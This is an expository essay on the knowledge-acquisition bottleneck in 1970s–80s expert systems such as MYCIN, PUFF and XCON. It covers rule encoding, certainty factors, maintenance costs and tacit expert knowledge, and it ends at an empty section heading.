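# The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in expert systems, and whether language models remove it

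## What was an expert system, and what was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck?

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a specialised field by applying stored expert knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. University researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s to interpret chemical data and diagnose disease. In the 1980s companies adopted the method for work such as configuring computers, which was the job of a well-known system called R1 or XCON. To write the rules, somebody had to find out what experts knew and put it in a notation that a machine could execute. This work, which the builders called knowledge acquisition, turned out to be so slow that they called it the bottleneck of their field.

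People often cite the bottleneck as a reason why symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit symbols and rules, lost ground to methods that learn from data. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can read a medical guideline and write a formal rule. If they do this well, they may have removed the bottleneck. Whether they have depends on what knowledge acquisition involved, which is easiest to see in a real system.

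### Rules and the engine that applies them

In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford University began building MYCIN, a program to advise physicians on which bacteria were probably causing a blood infection or meningitis and which drugs to give. The group looked back on the project in a 1984 book. In the foreword, Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems", but added that its builders reserved that place for DENDRAL, an older program from the same laboratory that worked out the structure of organic molecules from instrument readings.

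The opening chapter of that book, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base stores rules and facts, and the inference engine is the general program that applies them to a case.

The Stanford group came to this separation by experience. The group's chapter *Knowledge Engineering* recalls that the earliest DENDRAL stored carbon's atomic weight of 12 in the program code, so a programmer had to edit the code to add a new element or isotope. The team moved such facts into lists of data, where adding one was trivial, and later put much of DENDRAL's chemistry into rules. MYCIN had this design from the start, with about 200 rules in its original version and almost 500 by 1978.

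### One conclusion, traced

MYCIN's engine worked mainly by backward chaining: it started from a goal and searched back through the rules for data that would settle it. (Forward chaining runs the other way, from known data to whatever follows.) Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes how a consultation unfolds from a single goal rule. Under that rule, if some organism requires treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that the laboratory cultures may have missed, then it should list the possible drugs and choose the best. The search for the first condition goes roughly like this:

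1. The engine looks up the rules that can conclude that an organism requires treatment. One is Rule 90, under which an organism associated with significant disease requires it.
2. Rule 90 can fire only if the significance of the organism is known, so significance becomes a new goal. Five rules bear on it. Under Rule 38, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
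3. Rule 38 needs the site of the culture. No rule infers the site, so the program prints a question, and the physician types the answer.
4. The answer settles Rule 38, whose conclusion feeds Rule 90, whose conclusion feeds the goal rule.

The engine also has to identify the organism. In plain words, one rule for this is that if the organism stains gram-negative (in a standard dye test), is rod-shaped, and is aerobic (grows with oxygen), then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

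The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how far the evidence supports a conclusion. At +1 the conclusion is certainly true and at −1 certainly false. At 0 there is either no evidence or an even balance. Facts about the patient carry certainty factors too, because a physician can be unsure of an answer and because the program may have inferred the fact from other uncertain rules. In Shortliffe's worked case the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape stands at 0.8 and aerobic growth at 0.6. The engine takes the weakest of the three conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

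min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Had any condition stood at 0.2 or below, the engine would have treated it as false and dropped the rule. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, the engine combines the two results, X and Y, by the formula

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

so that each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. A second rule worth 0.4, for instance, would lift 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. The order of the two rules makes no difference.

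The engine only looked up rules, took a minimum and multiplied. The medical knowledge came from a physician, who decided that these three laboratory signs point to this family of bacteria and set the strength of that link at 0.8. The engine had no way to detect a mistake in either judgment.

### Why the knowledge mattered more than the engine

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) turned this into a general thesis in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. He had helped to start DENDRAL in 1965, when many researchers hoped to find powerful reasoning methods that would work on any problem. He argued that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge it contains, and only "very secondarily" from the generality and power of its inference method. A program therefore needed extensive knowledge, even if its methods were weak. He pointed out that human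 expertise is similarly specialized, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

Feigenbaum's most striking evidence came from a single molecule, for which DENDRAL would have generated more than 1.25 million candidate structures using only its knowledge of mass spectrometry. When the team added a simple theory of nuclear magnetic resonance, only the correct candidate remained. Feigenbaum reports dozens of similar results. MYCIN provided further evidence. Its inference engine was simple, yet in a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic, in 90% of cases a majority of the expert judges rated its decisions the same as, or as good as, their own.

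These results show that added knowledge can help enormously. They are weaker evidence for the other half of the thesis, that inference matters little, because the DENDRAL comparison varied the knowledge but not the method. One of Feigenbaum's own examples even counts somewhat against that half. No human could match DENDRAL's structure generator at listing the structures that fit a set of constraints, and the generator relied on an algorithm mathematically proven to miss no legal structure and repeat none. But on the harder and more useful task of interpreting instrument data, DENDRAL matched human experts only for the few families of molecules whose specialist knowledge the team had put in. Anyone who wanted to build a useful system therefore still needed to get the specialist's knowledge.

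Much of that knowledge was not in print. Feigenbaum distinguished the facts of a field from its heuristics, the rules of good guessing and good practice that practitioners learn from experience. MYCIN's builders could copy facts into a table, such as the fact that *Bacteroides* bacteria grow without oxygen. An example of a heuristic is the habit one of their physicians had of asking about a certain kind of skin lesion only when he already suspected a *Pseudomonas* infection, and becoming surer if the lesions were there. Feigenbaum wrote that what masters of a craft really know is "not written in the textbooks of the masters", and he thought this was why doctors and scientists train by apprenticeship. He believed the experts were willing to share what they knew but could not easily put it into words, a difficulty that philosophers discuss as tacit knowledge.

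### The expert and the outsider

Feigenbaum believed that a patient second person, whom he called the knowledge engineer, could still uncover such knowledge by working through many specific problems with the expert. The domain expert is the practitioner whose knowledge the system is meant to contain, such as an infectious-disease physician for MYCIN. The knowledge engineer questions the expert, chooses how to represent the answers, writes the rules and builds the early versions of the program. The ordinary physicians who would consult the finished system normally took no part in building it.

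The knowledge engineer was usually an outsider to the domain because few people knew both the domain and programming. In the 1950s and 1960s, AI programmers could serve as their own experts because they wrote programs about games, puzzles and mathematics, but they could not do so for infectious disease. Few physicians, in turn, knew LISP, the programming language the Stanford group used. The MYCIN team wrote in *Knowledge Engineering* that communication between engineer and expert is bound to suffer because the engineer, by definition, knows far less about the subject. They added that the words an expert uses to explain the subject to a novice are probably not good enough for solving hard problems in it.

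Some of the best-known systems were exceptions. Edward Shortliffe, who built the first MYCIN, was a medical student who had discovered AI in a computer science course. DENDRAL's representation of molecules was close enough to the one chemists use that in later years the chemists did most of the extending themselves. Both cases suggest that the need for an outsider depended on who happened to have the skills, and that a shared notation could narrow the distance between outsider and expert.

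### How the problem got its name

Writers usually cite Feigenbaum's 1977 paper for the bottleneck. He mentions it briefly in a historical note on META-DENDRAL, a program that derived rules of mass spectrometry from data. He writes that one motive for the project was the recognition that acquiring domain knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use. His closing list of the problems that knowledge engineers then faced has no separate entry for knowledge acquisition. It covers inadequate hardware, the difficulty of delivering systems to users, the lack of reusable software, a shortage of trained knowledge engineers, and funding.

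By 1980, Feigenbaum was calling knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck problem". In *Knowledge Engineering* (1980), he compared the work to a cottage industry, in which people make each article by hand. The observation was older, however. In a later chapter with the same main title, the MYCIN team wrote that the problem had been obvious from early work on DENDRAL, and cited a 1970 paper by Bruce Buchanan and colleagues.

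Calling knowledge acquisition a "bottleneck" means that it is difficult and that it, more than the other stages, limits how many systems anyone can build. Part of the reason is that the engine is separate from the knowledge base and can be reused. The Stanford group took the infection rules out of MYCIN, put in rules about the lungs, and had the working core of a second system, PUFF. The lung rules had to be new, and so would the rules for any third field. As ready-made engines became available, writing the rules by hand took up a growing share of the remaining work.

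### Four kinds of work

The MYCIN team defined knowledge acquisition as the "transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise" from a source to a program. The source could be a textbook or a set of records as well as a person. If the term also covers keeping the knowledge right once it is in the program, as it must in any account of cost, then it takes in four kinds of work:

- Elicitation is getting the expert to reveal what they know, by interview, observation or worked cases. Shortliffe, for example, used a quickly built prototype to show two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting.
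- Encoding is writing knowledge in a formal notation that a program can execute. In the usual routine, as van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, describes it, the expert stated a piece of medicine in English and a programmer converted it to LISP, where the condition that an organism is rod-shaped became `(SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD)`.
- Checking is establishing that the rules express what the expert meant and give right answers. After changing a rule, MYCIN's knowledge engineers reran old cases to see whether any had gone wrong.
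- Maintenance is changing the rules as errors appear and as the domain changes. MYCIN's drug rules contained the chance that bacteria found at Stanford's hospital would respond to each drug, and somebody would have to adjust those figures as resistance shifted.

In practice these overlapped. The physician's habit of asking about skin lesions only when *Pseudomonas* is already suspected takes one sentence to state, so it was easy to elicit once the physician had mentioned it. It was harder to encode, because the rule uses the organism's identity both as a condition and as its conclusion. A plain backward-chaining engine trying to establish the identity would keep returning to this rule in an endless loop. Shortliffe had to change the engine, which was supposed to be independent of medicine, so that it ran all the other identity rules first and left rules of this kind until last.

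The team had also assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the existing ones or learning how the engine would use it. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that both assumptions were wrong. Experts found it hard to choose a certainty factor for a rule in isolation, and some wanted to see similar rules first so they could judge whether the new one was stronger or weaker.

Checking the system also sent the expert and the engineer back to the beginning. The expert proposed a change, and the engineer made it and reran the old cases. If any of them now came out wrong, the two met again. If none did, the expert tried new cases until one failed, and the cycle restarted. It ended only when a substantial number of cases had passed without trouble. The MYCIN team thought the time this cycle took was one of the key problems in building an expert system. They had tried to speed up almost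 every step with software, and later concluded that they had underestimated the intellectual effort a good knowledge base requires.

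## What did it cost to write the rules and keep them right?

PUFF, the system for interpreting lung tests that the Stanford group built on MYCIN's engine, shows how quickly the work could go. Its builders chose 100 cases that covered the various lung diseases and worked through them with a specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. They turned what they learned into rules, ran more cases, and took the wrong diagnoses back to the expert, who was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps. They ended up with 55 rules, which according to Feigenbaum took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 10 person-weeks of the engineers'. On average, each rule took under an hour of the expert's time and about a day of engineering at most.

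The team then tested PUFF on 150 cases not used to write the rules. Its diagnoses matched the expert's in roughly 90% to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on whether severity had to match exactly or could differ by one degree.

The task suited the method unusually well. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) point out in *PUFF* that the field was small, that all the measurements came from one laboratory and were already in its computer, and that specialists tend to word their reports similarly. MYCIN's results, by contrast, often suffered because its knowledge base didn't cover the other diseases a patient had.

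But PUFF then grew from 55 rules to about 250 by 1980, and Aikins and colleagues count 64 in the research version at Stanford and 400 in the version that the hospital used every day. The builders had translated the rules into BASIC to run them on the hospital's own computer. After that, a change to one version was sometimes hard to make in the other. Changing one rule also sometimes altered the behavior of other rules in unexpected ways.

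In a later test on 144 new cases, the hospital version of PUFF came within one degree of severity of its own expert on 96% of diagnoses, and of an outside physician on 89%. The two physicians agreed with each other on 92%. The rules reflected one specialist's judgment, apparently including some points on which another specialist would disagree.

### R1 and the special cases

R1 had a bigger job, which was to configure computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors had to check that each order was complete and work out where its parts, typically about 90, should go in the cabinets. Digital had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott (1981) recounts how he built R1, which Digital called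 XCON, for the task at Carnegie Mellon University.

McDermott took about three person-months to build a prototype of some 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly. That figure excludes much of the elicitation, which Dick Caruso, an engineer at Digital, had already done. Caruso had divided the task into subtasks and described the actions each one called for, and he gave McDermott two manuals full of details.

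McDermott guessed from the prototype's mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He ran more orders and showed the results to Digital's configuration experts. Whenever an expert found a fault, the two discussed what was special about the situation and what R1 should have done. One discussion could produce several rules, because the fault reminded the expert of related situations. By the end of September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules, three times as many as the prototype. McDermott was surprised that it had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. He could not have asked for this knowledge at the start, because the experts apparently noticed what was missing only when they saw the program go wrong.

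Getting R1 to this point took less than a person-year of work. Caruso also had to complete the component database, which grew from fewer than 100 descriptions to 420, each with eight to ten pieces of information. No single source at Digital had all of this information, and collecting it took about three person-months.

### Why the cost per rule is misleading

These figures give a rough idea of how fast people could write rules:

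| Work | Rules | Effort | Rules per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF, first version (1977) | 55 | under 10 person-weeks | at least 24 |
| R1, prototype (1979) | about 250 | about 3 person-months | about 83 |
| R1, first working version (1979) | about 750 | under 12 person-months | at least 62 |
| R1, rewritten version (1980) | about 500 | about 4 person-months | about 125 |

The rewrite of R1 shows what is wrong with measuring work per rule. By that measure, R1's rules took much less work than PUFF's, and the rewrite was the most productive work of all. In early 1980 McDermott and three colleagues wrote R1 again in OPS5, a newer version of its rule language. They found rules that duplicated one another, and places where one general rule could replace many special ones. About 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was finished turned out to be unnecessary. The new program could do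 some things that the old one could not, with 250 fewer rules, so four months of skilled work would count as negative output if measured by the growth of the knowledge base.

Rules also differ in size. The MYCIN rule for identifying Enterobacteriaceae has three conditions, while an R1 rule for fitting a certain kind of circuit board has eight. One of PUFF's rules covers two combinations of lung measurements, joined by "or", which another engineer might have written as two rules. The hospital version of PUFF had six times as many rules as the research version, but its clinical parameters (measurements, patient data and intermediate findings) numbered only 75, compared with 59 in the research version. Many of the extra rules probably dealt with finer combinations of much the same data.

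A count of rules also leaves out knowledge not written as rules. The table omits R1's component descriptions, which took about as long to collect as the prototype's rules took to write. Project Halo, a later effort to encode a chemistry textbook, calculated its costs per page rather than per rule.

### Checking the rules and putting them to work

In October and November 1979, Digital had six experts examine R1's output for the 50 most recently booked orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others, or 58 hours altogether. If all six attended throughout, that comes to about 350 hours of expert time, or roughly two person-months, compared with the three person-months it took to write the prototype.

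The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten were at a finer level of detail than the human configurers worked at. The experts were impressed, and Digital decided to start using R1 regularly.

People at Digital now expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon. Instead, between May and December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell into five roughly equal classes: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an input error, and a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report. The first three were faults in R1's own knowledge. If the split was exactly even, they accounted for three fifths of the reports, or about 24% of orders. That is close to the earlier test's rate of 12 mistakes in 50 orders, although the team had fixed those mistakes. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction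 of the possible orders. The average order had also become more complex since the test.

Some of the trouble came from the way the plants worked. About 20% of orders lacked a necessary component, and R1 added it, as McDermott had designed it to do. But the plants assembled what they could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a diagram that included the extra parts. McDermott and two people at Digital solved this in less than a person-month, with about 50 new rules. About 200 more rules covered customers' special requirements and the layout of equipment on the floor, and the problem reports led to another 100. R1 grew from about 500 rules to 850 between June and December 1980.

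McDermott saw this growth as evidence in favor of rules, since adding new capabilities had required almost no change to the existing ones. But he worried that R1's supporters thought of it as a program that somebody could finish, whereas he thought experts were never finished while they lived.

Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after R1. It had a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to work out how different parts of the company should use the program. The first working version had taken 12 person-months, as much work as this group put in every month. Some of the group's work went into extending R1 to other computers rather than maintaining it, but the first version was still clearly a small part of the total work.

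The people responsible for the rules also had to learn OPS5, and McDermott reports that each needed about three months to become proficient. Stephen Polit, who describes the handover from Digital's side in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), reports that Digital's group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the system by itself. To avoid repeating this, Digital later started a training program with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

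### Half the rules every year

XCON had 2,500 rules by the time Polit wrote. In 1987 it had 6,200, about 25 times as many as the prototype, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). XCON was unusually large. One industry analyst recalls in *AI memories* that only a few expert systems had thousands of rules.

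Digital's staff had to revise half of the 6,200 rules each year, which is 3,100 rules, or about 12 every working day. Each month they revised about as many rules as the entire prototype had contained. The number of edits may have been higher, since a rule can change more than once in a year.

Revising rules seems to have taken considerably longer than drafting them. If revising a rule had taken only as long as writing one did in 1979, three or four people could have done all this work, but Digital had assigned five people to the rules when there were fewer than 1,000 of them. The comparison is loose because those five also had other work.

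Maintaining ordinary business software was expensive too, and took up about half of companies' programming effort in the 1980s. XCON's particular problem was that it got harder to change as it grew. Its performance was still satisfactory, according to Soloway and colleagues, but maintaining that performance was expensive.

### Why a small change was risky

The rules were hard to change because they affected one another. At each step, R1's engine compared the rules with a description of the half-finished configuration and chose one whose conditions held. The rule's action then changed the description, which changed which rules could apply next. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. When more than one rule applied, the engine relied heavily on a preference for special cases, in which a rule that matched all the data another rule matched, plus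 something more, went first.

Suppose, for example, that a general rule puts a circuit board into any free slot. A more specific rule matches the same data plus the record of a connector panel, and checks that the panel has room before the board goes in. Because the specific rule goes first, the check always happens. Then Digital brings out a new cabinet, and a maintainer changes the general rule so that it also matches the cabinet's record. The specific rule no longer matches everything that the general rule matches, so the preference for special cases does not decide between them. The engine uses another criterion and may install the board without checking the panel. The maintainer never changed the specific rule, and each rule still looks correct when read alone.

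Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, argue more generally that if an engine uses such strategies to choose between rules, nobody can judge whether a piece of the knowledge base is correct out of context. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that systems like MYCIN contain knowledge specialized for a single task but often do not state the limits of that knowledge. A maintainer who wants to extend a rule without stated limits to a new product or a new kind of patient has to ask someone else whether it still holds.

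The number of possible interactions between rules also grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most of these pairs could never interfere with each other because McDermott had sorted R1's rules into groups by subtask, but a maintainer had to know which ones could.

After the 1980 rewrite of R1, McDermott warned that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a knowledge base convoluted and hard for its maintainers to understand. He expected R1 to need rewriting more than once.

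Digital did decide to rewrite XCON. It developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier maintenance might become, but the successor was still unfinished at the time. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues describe another of the project's measures in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. The product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the project divided the rules into modules, and each maintainer could specialize in one part of the product range. This reduced how much each person had to know, but Digital still needed enough specialists to cover all the parts. In 1992 Bench-Capon and Coenen still referred to the "ever growing team" that maintained XCON.

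### When the domain keeps changing

XCON is a single case, and in the 1980s there were few others to compare it with. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, call their system one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. But later projects in other fields had similar rates of change.

Wright and colleagues built a program at AT&T to configure telephone equipment. They found that some products changed almost as fast as Digital's, for which an estimated 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. The knowledge engineers could not control when the changes came. If the company launched a product before they had updated the program, the program could not produce a valid order for it. They also could not work out all the new rules from the equipment itself, because some constraints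 came from the marketing department or from the need to keep manufacturing costs down.

The law changes just as unpredictably. Bench-Capon and Coenen studied the clerks at British Coal who handled claims for work injuries. The clerks had to keep up with new court judgments, regulations, technical instructions and company policies, as well as changes in medical opinion and solicitors' tactics. These came to as many as 100 changes a year. Many were minor, but a system that missed them would soon be out of date. A program for diagnosing faults in a machine, by contrast, might need little more than corrections until the machine became obsolete. Bench-Capon and Coenen concluded that maintenance, more than construction, was the greatest barrier to the practical use of legal expert systems.

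Bench-Capon and Coenen also showed how an expert's wording of a rule can make it harder to maintain. One British state pension was for people who had been over pension age, then 65 for men and 60 for women, on July 5, 1948. A clerk in the early 1990s might have simplified this to a rule that allowed claims from men of at least 108 and women of at least 103. That rule picks out the right people, but someone has to change it every July 5. And if Parliament altered the pension ages, a maintainer looking for the rules that depended on them would find no mention of 65 or 60 in this one. Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore wanted the formal rules to follow the structure of the legal text, with a separate rule for each provision, even where an expert would naturally combine provisions.

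## Why was it hard for an outsider to write down what an expert knew?

The clerk who says that a pension is open to men aged 108 or over has at least stated a rule, but many experts could not state their rules, or stated rules that they did not follow. People who built and studied expert systems offered several explanations: experts cannot describe much of what they do; they make their work sound tidier than it is; the engineer knows too little about the field to notice what is missing; the notation is poorly suited to the knowledge; and experts disagree. Writers often treat these explanations as one, but each calls for a different remedy. A physician who learns to program can do without the engineer if the only trouble is that the engineer knows no medicine, but learning to program will not help much if physicians cannot say how they reach a diagnosis.

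### Skills that experts cannot put into words

Feigenbaum believed that experts had rules in their heads but were no longer aware of them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, quote him as saying that an expert "doesn't always know exactly what it is he knows". He compared expertise to tying one's shoes, which takes close attention at first and almost none after years of practice. He called such knowledge "compiled", like a program translated into a form that a computer can run but people can hardly read. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already made this kind of knowledge famous as "tacit", with the remark that we can know more than we can tell.

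*Automated Support for Building and Extending Expert Models* (Musen, 1989) describes how expertise becomes automatic. A learner starts by working out which action suits which circumstances, often rehearsing the steps in words. With practice, the learner stops using the words and eventually acts correctly without being aware of the steps. Experts may still be able to recite what they learned as novices, but they no longer work that way. The knowledge an engineer most wants is therefore often the knowledge the expert is least able to talk about. Paul Johnson, who studied how physicians make diagnoses, called this the paradox of expertise.

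Some of the evidence comes from stockbrokers. In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein asked brokers how much weight they gave to various factors when choosing investments, then estimated the weights statistically from the brokers' actual decisions. The two sets of weights matched poorly, and the match was worse for more experienced brokers, as one would expect if practice makes knowledge tacit. However, a broker might care about one factor only when another is present. If the statistical model simply added the factors up, it would make an accurate self-description look wrong.

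Experts were seldom completely unable to say what they knew. Digital's experts could explain R1's special cases once they saw the program get an order wrong, so a good deal of tacit knowledge came out one mistake at a time. This made elicitation slow, and the engineer had no way of knowing how much was still to come.

### Plausible accounts of how experts think

Experts who cannot explain a decision usually offer an explanation anyway. Johnson saw this when he took classes at the University of Minnesota's medical school and watched one of his teachers, a physician, treat patients on the wards. The way the teacher treated patients seemed to contradict the methods he taught. When Johnson pointed this out, the teacher said, "I don't know how I actually do diagnosis". He had to teach something, so he made up plausible methods and hoped that the students could turn them into effective ones.

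This physician knew that he was making things up, but people in experiments that Musen cites often did not notice what had influenced their response, or even that anything had. When asked to explain themselves, they relied on general beliefs about why people act as they do, and they did not realize that the explanation might be wrong.

For a knowledge engineer, a plausible answer can be worse than no answer, because it goes into the knowledge base and hides the gap. A second opinion may not expose the gap, because according to Musen, whole professions endorse these reconstructed methods and most major textbooks are based on them. A review of elicitation techniques, *First generation expert systems* (1988), criticizes system builders for tending to overvalue both textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solved problems.

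In the most direct test, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared plant pathologists' stated rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a learning program had derived from a library of cases. The program's rules agreed with the pathologists' own diagnoses more often than the stated rules did. The result also counts against the more pessimistic view that no set of rules could capture what experts do. Rules could describe these experts' decisions quite well, but interviewing the experts was not the best way to find them.

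Some researchers concluded that engineers should try to recover the reasoning experts actually use, by watching them work or having them think aloud. Musen judged these methods cumbersome and often impractical. He preferred to abandon the idea, found in the MYCIN team's definition of knowledge acquisition, that expertise passes from the expert to the machine. In his view, the engineer and the expert each start with a rough model of how the expert solves problems, and they revise their models until the two agree. Where the expert's account has a gap, the engineer helps to fill it with steps that would plausibly reach the goal. The finished knowledge base is then a theory of the expert's behavior, like a scientist's theory of the weather.

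If Musen is right, a tidy reconstruction is acceptable as long as it gives good answers, and the rules of MYCIN and PUFF often did. But an expert's agreement that a rule looks right is weak evidence, because reconstructed rules look right to experts too, so the engineer has to test the rules on cases.

### What the engineer did not know to ask

The MYCIN team reports in *Knowledge Engineering* that the hardest part of the work came at the start, when the engineer had to help the expert name the field's concepts and lay out how they were related. The engineer needed to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and the team spent considerable time trying to understand their experts' broader view of diagnosis and treatment. Once they had a framework, they could add rules quickly, and the work sped up further as the engineer learned more medicine and the expert learned more about the program.

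That suggests an outsider's ignorance is mainly a problem at the start. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought it was more fundamental than that. She did long fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, observing them in a way that they rarely observed their experts. In the essays collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us* after her death in 1997, she examined what the builders assumed about knowledge and about the people who would use their programs.

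Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course in the history of computing, summarizes what she found in several academic laboratories. The engineers thought it was obvious that knowledge is something an expert has and a novice lacks, and that it works by formal rules that hold everywhere. They assumed all the useful knowledge was in the expert's mind. They relied on interviews, whereas a social scientist would also have watched people work and compared what they did with what they said. Most projects used a single expert and treated that person's views as representative of the field.

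The engineers who interviewed experts left out a lot of knowledge. An interview yields only what the expert is conscious of, so it misses tacit knowledge. The engineers also tended to ignore common sense and social knowledge, and they overlooked knowledge built into the organization around the expert.

Forsythe noticed that the engineers also left things out when they described their own work. In a 1993 article, she connects these omissions to a familiar weakness of expert systems, which perform well inside their field but fail abruptly just beyond it. Their builders called this falling off the "knowledge cliff". She thought that it came partly from the builders' unexamined assumptions about what was worth recording, though they considered it a purely technical problem.

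Some of the knowledge R1 needed was not in any one expert's head. Its makers had consulted Digital's configuration experts at length, but learned only after the program was in use that the plants did not want it to add missing components. This fits Forsythe's point about where knowledge is found, but the quick repair also shows that knowledge nobody thought to mention can be easy to encode once somebody mentions it.

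Her fieldwork does not show how many failures such omissions caused, and nobody seems to have counted. Roy raises another objection, that the engineers in the fieldwork may have held a narrow idea of knowledge because of their tools. If a program can only run if-then rules, an engineer who has to deliver a working program will soon treat knowledge as whatever fits into those rules.

### Fitting knowledge to the notation

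An early tool for adding rules to MYCIN shows what the fitting involved. In an example from 1974, reproduced in *Knowledge Engineering*, the user types the conditions of a rule in a restricted kind of English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic, it came from the blood, and "you think" it entered through the gut. The conclusion is that it is "probably" a *Bacteroides*. The program then prints the rule back for approval, with several changes:

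- The program splits "gram-negative rod", which a physician uses as a single description, into two separate conditions, one for the stain and one for the shape.
- It does not accept "probably" as an answer. It asks for a number from 1 to 10, the user types 9, and the rule now offers "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)".
- The words "you think" disappear. MYCIN recorded doubts about a patient as certainty factors attached to the facts, so the rule had no place for them.

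The first change is harmless. For the second, the expert has to choose between 0.9 and 0.8, a distinction that ordinary medical talk never requires, and experts found these numbers hard to choose. The third is reasonable, but a physician would need to know how the program handled uncertainty to see why. The physician approving the printed rule had to judge whether it still meant the same thing, which is a different skill from diagnosing infections.

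Gruber and Cohen (1987), in *Design for Acquisition*, treat this mismatch between the notation and the way experts express their knowledge as the central problem of knowledge acquisition. They proposed designing the notation around the expert, and tried this in a medical system called MUM. DENDRAL, whose notation was close to the chemists' own, gives their view some support.

A familiar notation cannot supply knowledge that the expert has never expressed. A mismatch between the expert's explanation and the formal notation also causes more trouble when the engineer does not know the subject. A chemist would probably object if a formal rule left out an important qualification, but an engineer might not notice.

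### When experts disagree

If two specialists would treat the same patient differently, an engineer who writes down both sets of rules gets a program that contradicts itself. The standard advice was to avoid fields where experts disagreed, according to *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques* (Heatherton and Vikan, 1990), a review for the US Air Force. One checklist reproduced in the review lists controversy among experts as a reason not to build a system at all, because conflicting rules make the system hard to program and verify.

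When builders went ahead, they usually avoided the conflict by choosing one expert. PUFF was built this way, and this did little harm because its expert and an outside physician seldom differed by much. In a field with wider disagreement, the choice of expert would determine many of the program's answers, and users might never learn that other specialists would have answered differently. Disagreement therefore mainly made the rules less useful to someone who trusted a different expert, and did less to slow the work of writing them.

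Heatherton and Vikan also reproduce Donald Waterman's list of conditions a project had to meet to be possible. Genuine experts must exist, agree on solutions and be able to articulate their methods. The task must require only mental skills and no common sense, and it must be neither too difficult nor poorly understood. Builders who followed this advice excluded the tasks on which elicitation would have been hardest. Their successes show that the method worked on tasks that met these conditions, but not that experts can generally explain their methods.

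### Knowledge that belongs to a community

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe in principle, if somebody put in the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
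- Collective tacit knowledge is the property of a society, such as the rules of a language.

Riding a bicycle takes somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to get through traffic, where a rider has to understand what other people expect. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins calls a third kind, relational knowledge, the key to telling the three apart.

Collins's most unusual claim, as Taber's review *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013) explains it, is that collective knowledge is located in society itself. He compares the brains of society's members to the connected neurons of a single brain. Individuals draw on this knowledge by taking part in the life of the community, as children pick up a language, and they have to keep taking part because the community keeps changing. If so, even a patient interview with one member would capture only that member's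 current share.

Most of the knowledge that builders of expert systems struggled to get was relational by this classification. Somebody could describe the physician's habit of asking about skin lesions, or what the plants did with an incomplete order, once the question came up. Somatic knowledge mattered little because the builders chose tasks that needed only thinking. The knowledge that claims clerks at British Coal relied on to keep up with solicitors' tactics is better described as collective. An engineer could write down what the clerks knew in a given month, but the program would go out of date while the clerks kept learning on the job.

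Polanyi made the argument more generally, writing that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". According to *Introduction* (2014), a book chapter on tacit knowledge, Collins restates this as the point that a string of symbols means nothing until somebody interprets it. MYCIN could apply its rule about normally sterile parts of the body only because the physician at the keyboard knew how to describe where a culture came from. The program relied on its users for knowledge that its rules left out, which worked well enough while those users were physicians.

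Collins's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much of any particular expert's skill is collective. The share is probably small for a task as standardized as PUFF's.

### Is expertise made of rules at all?

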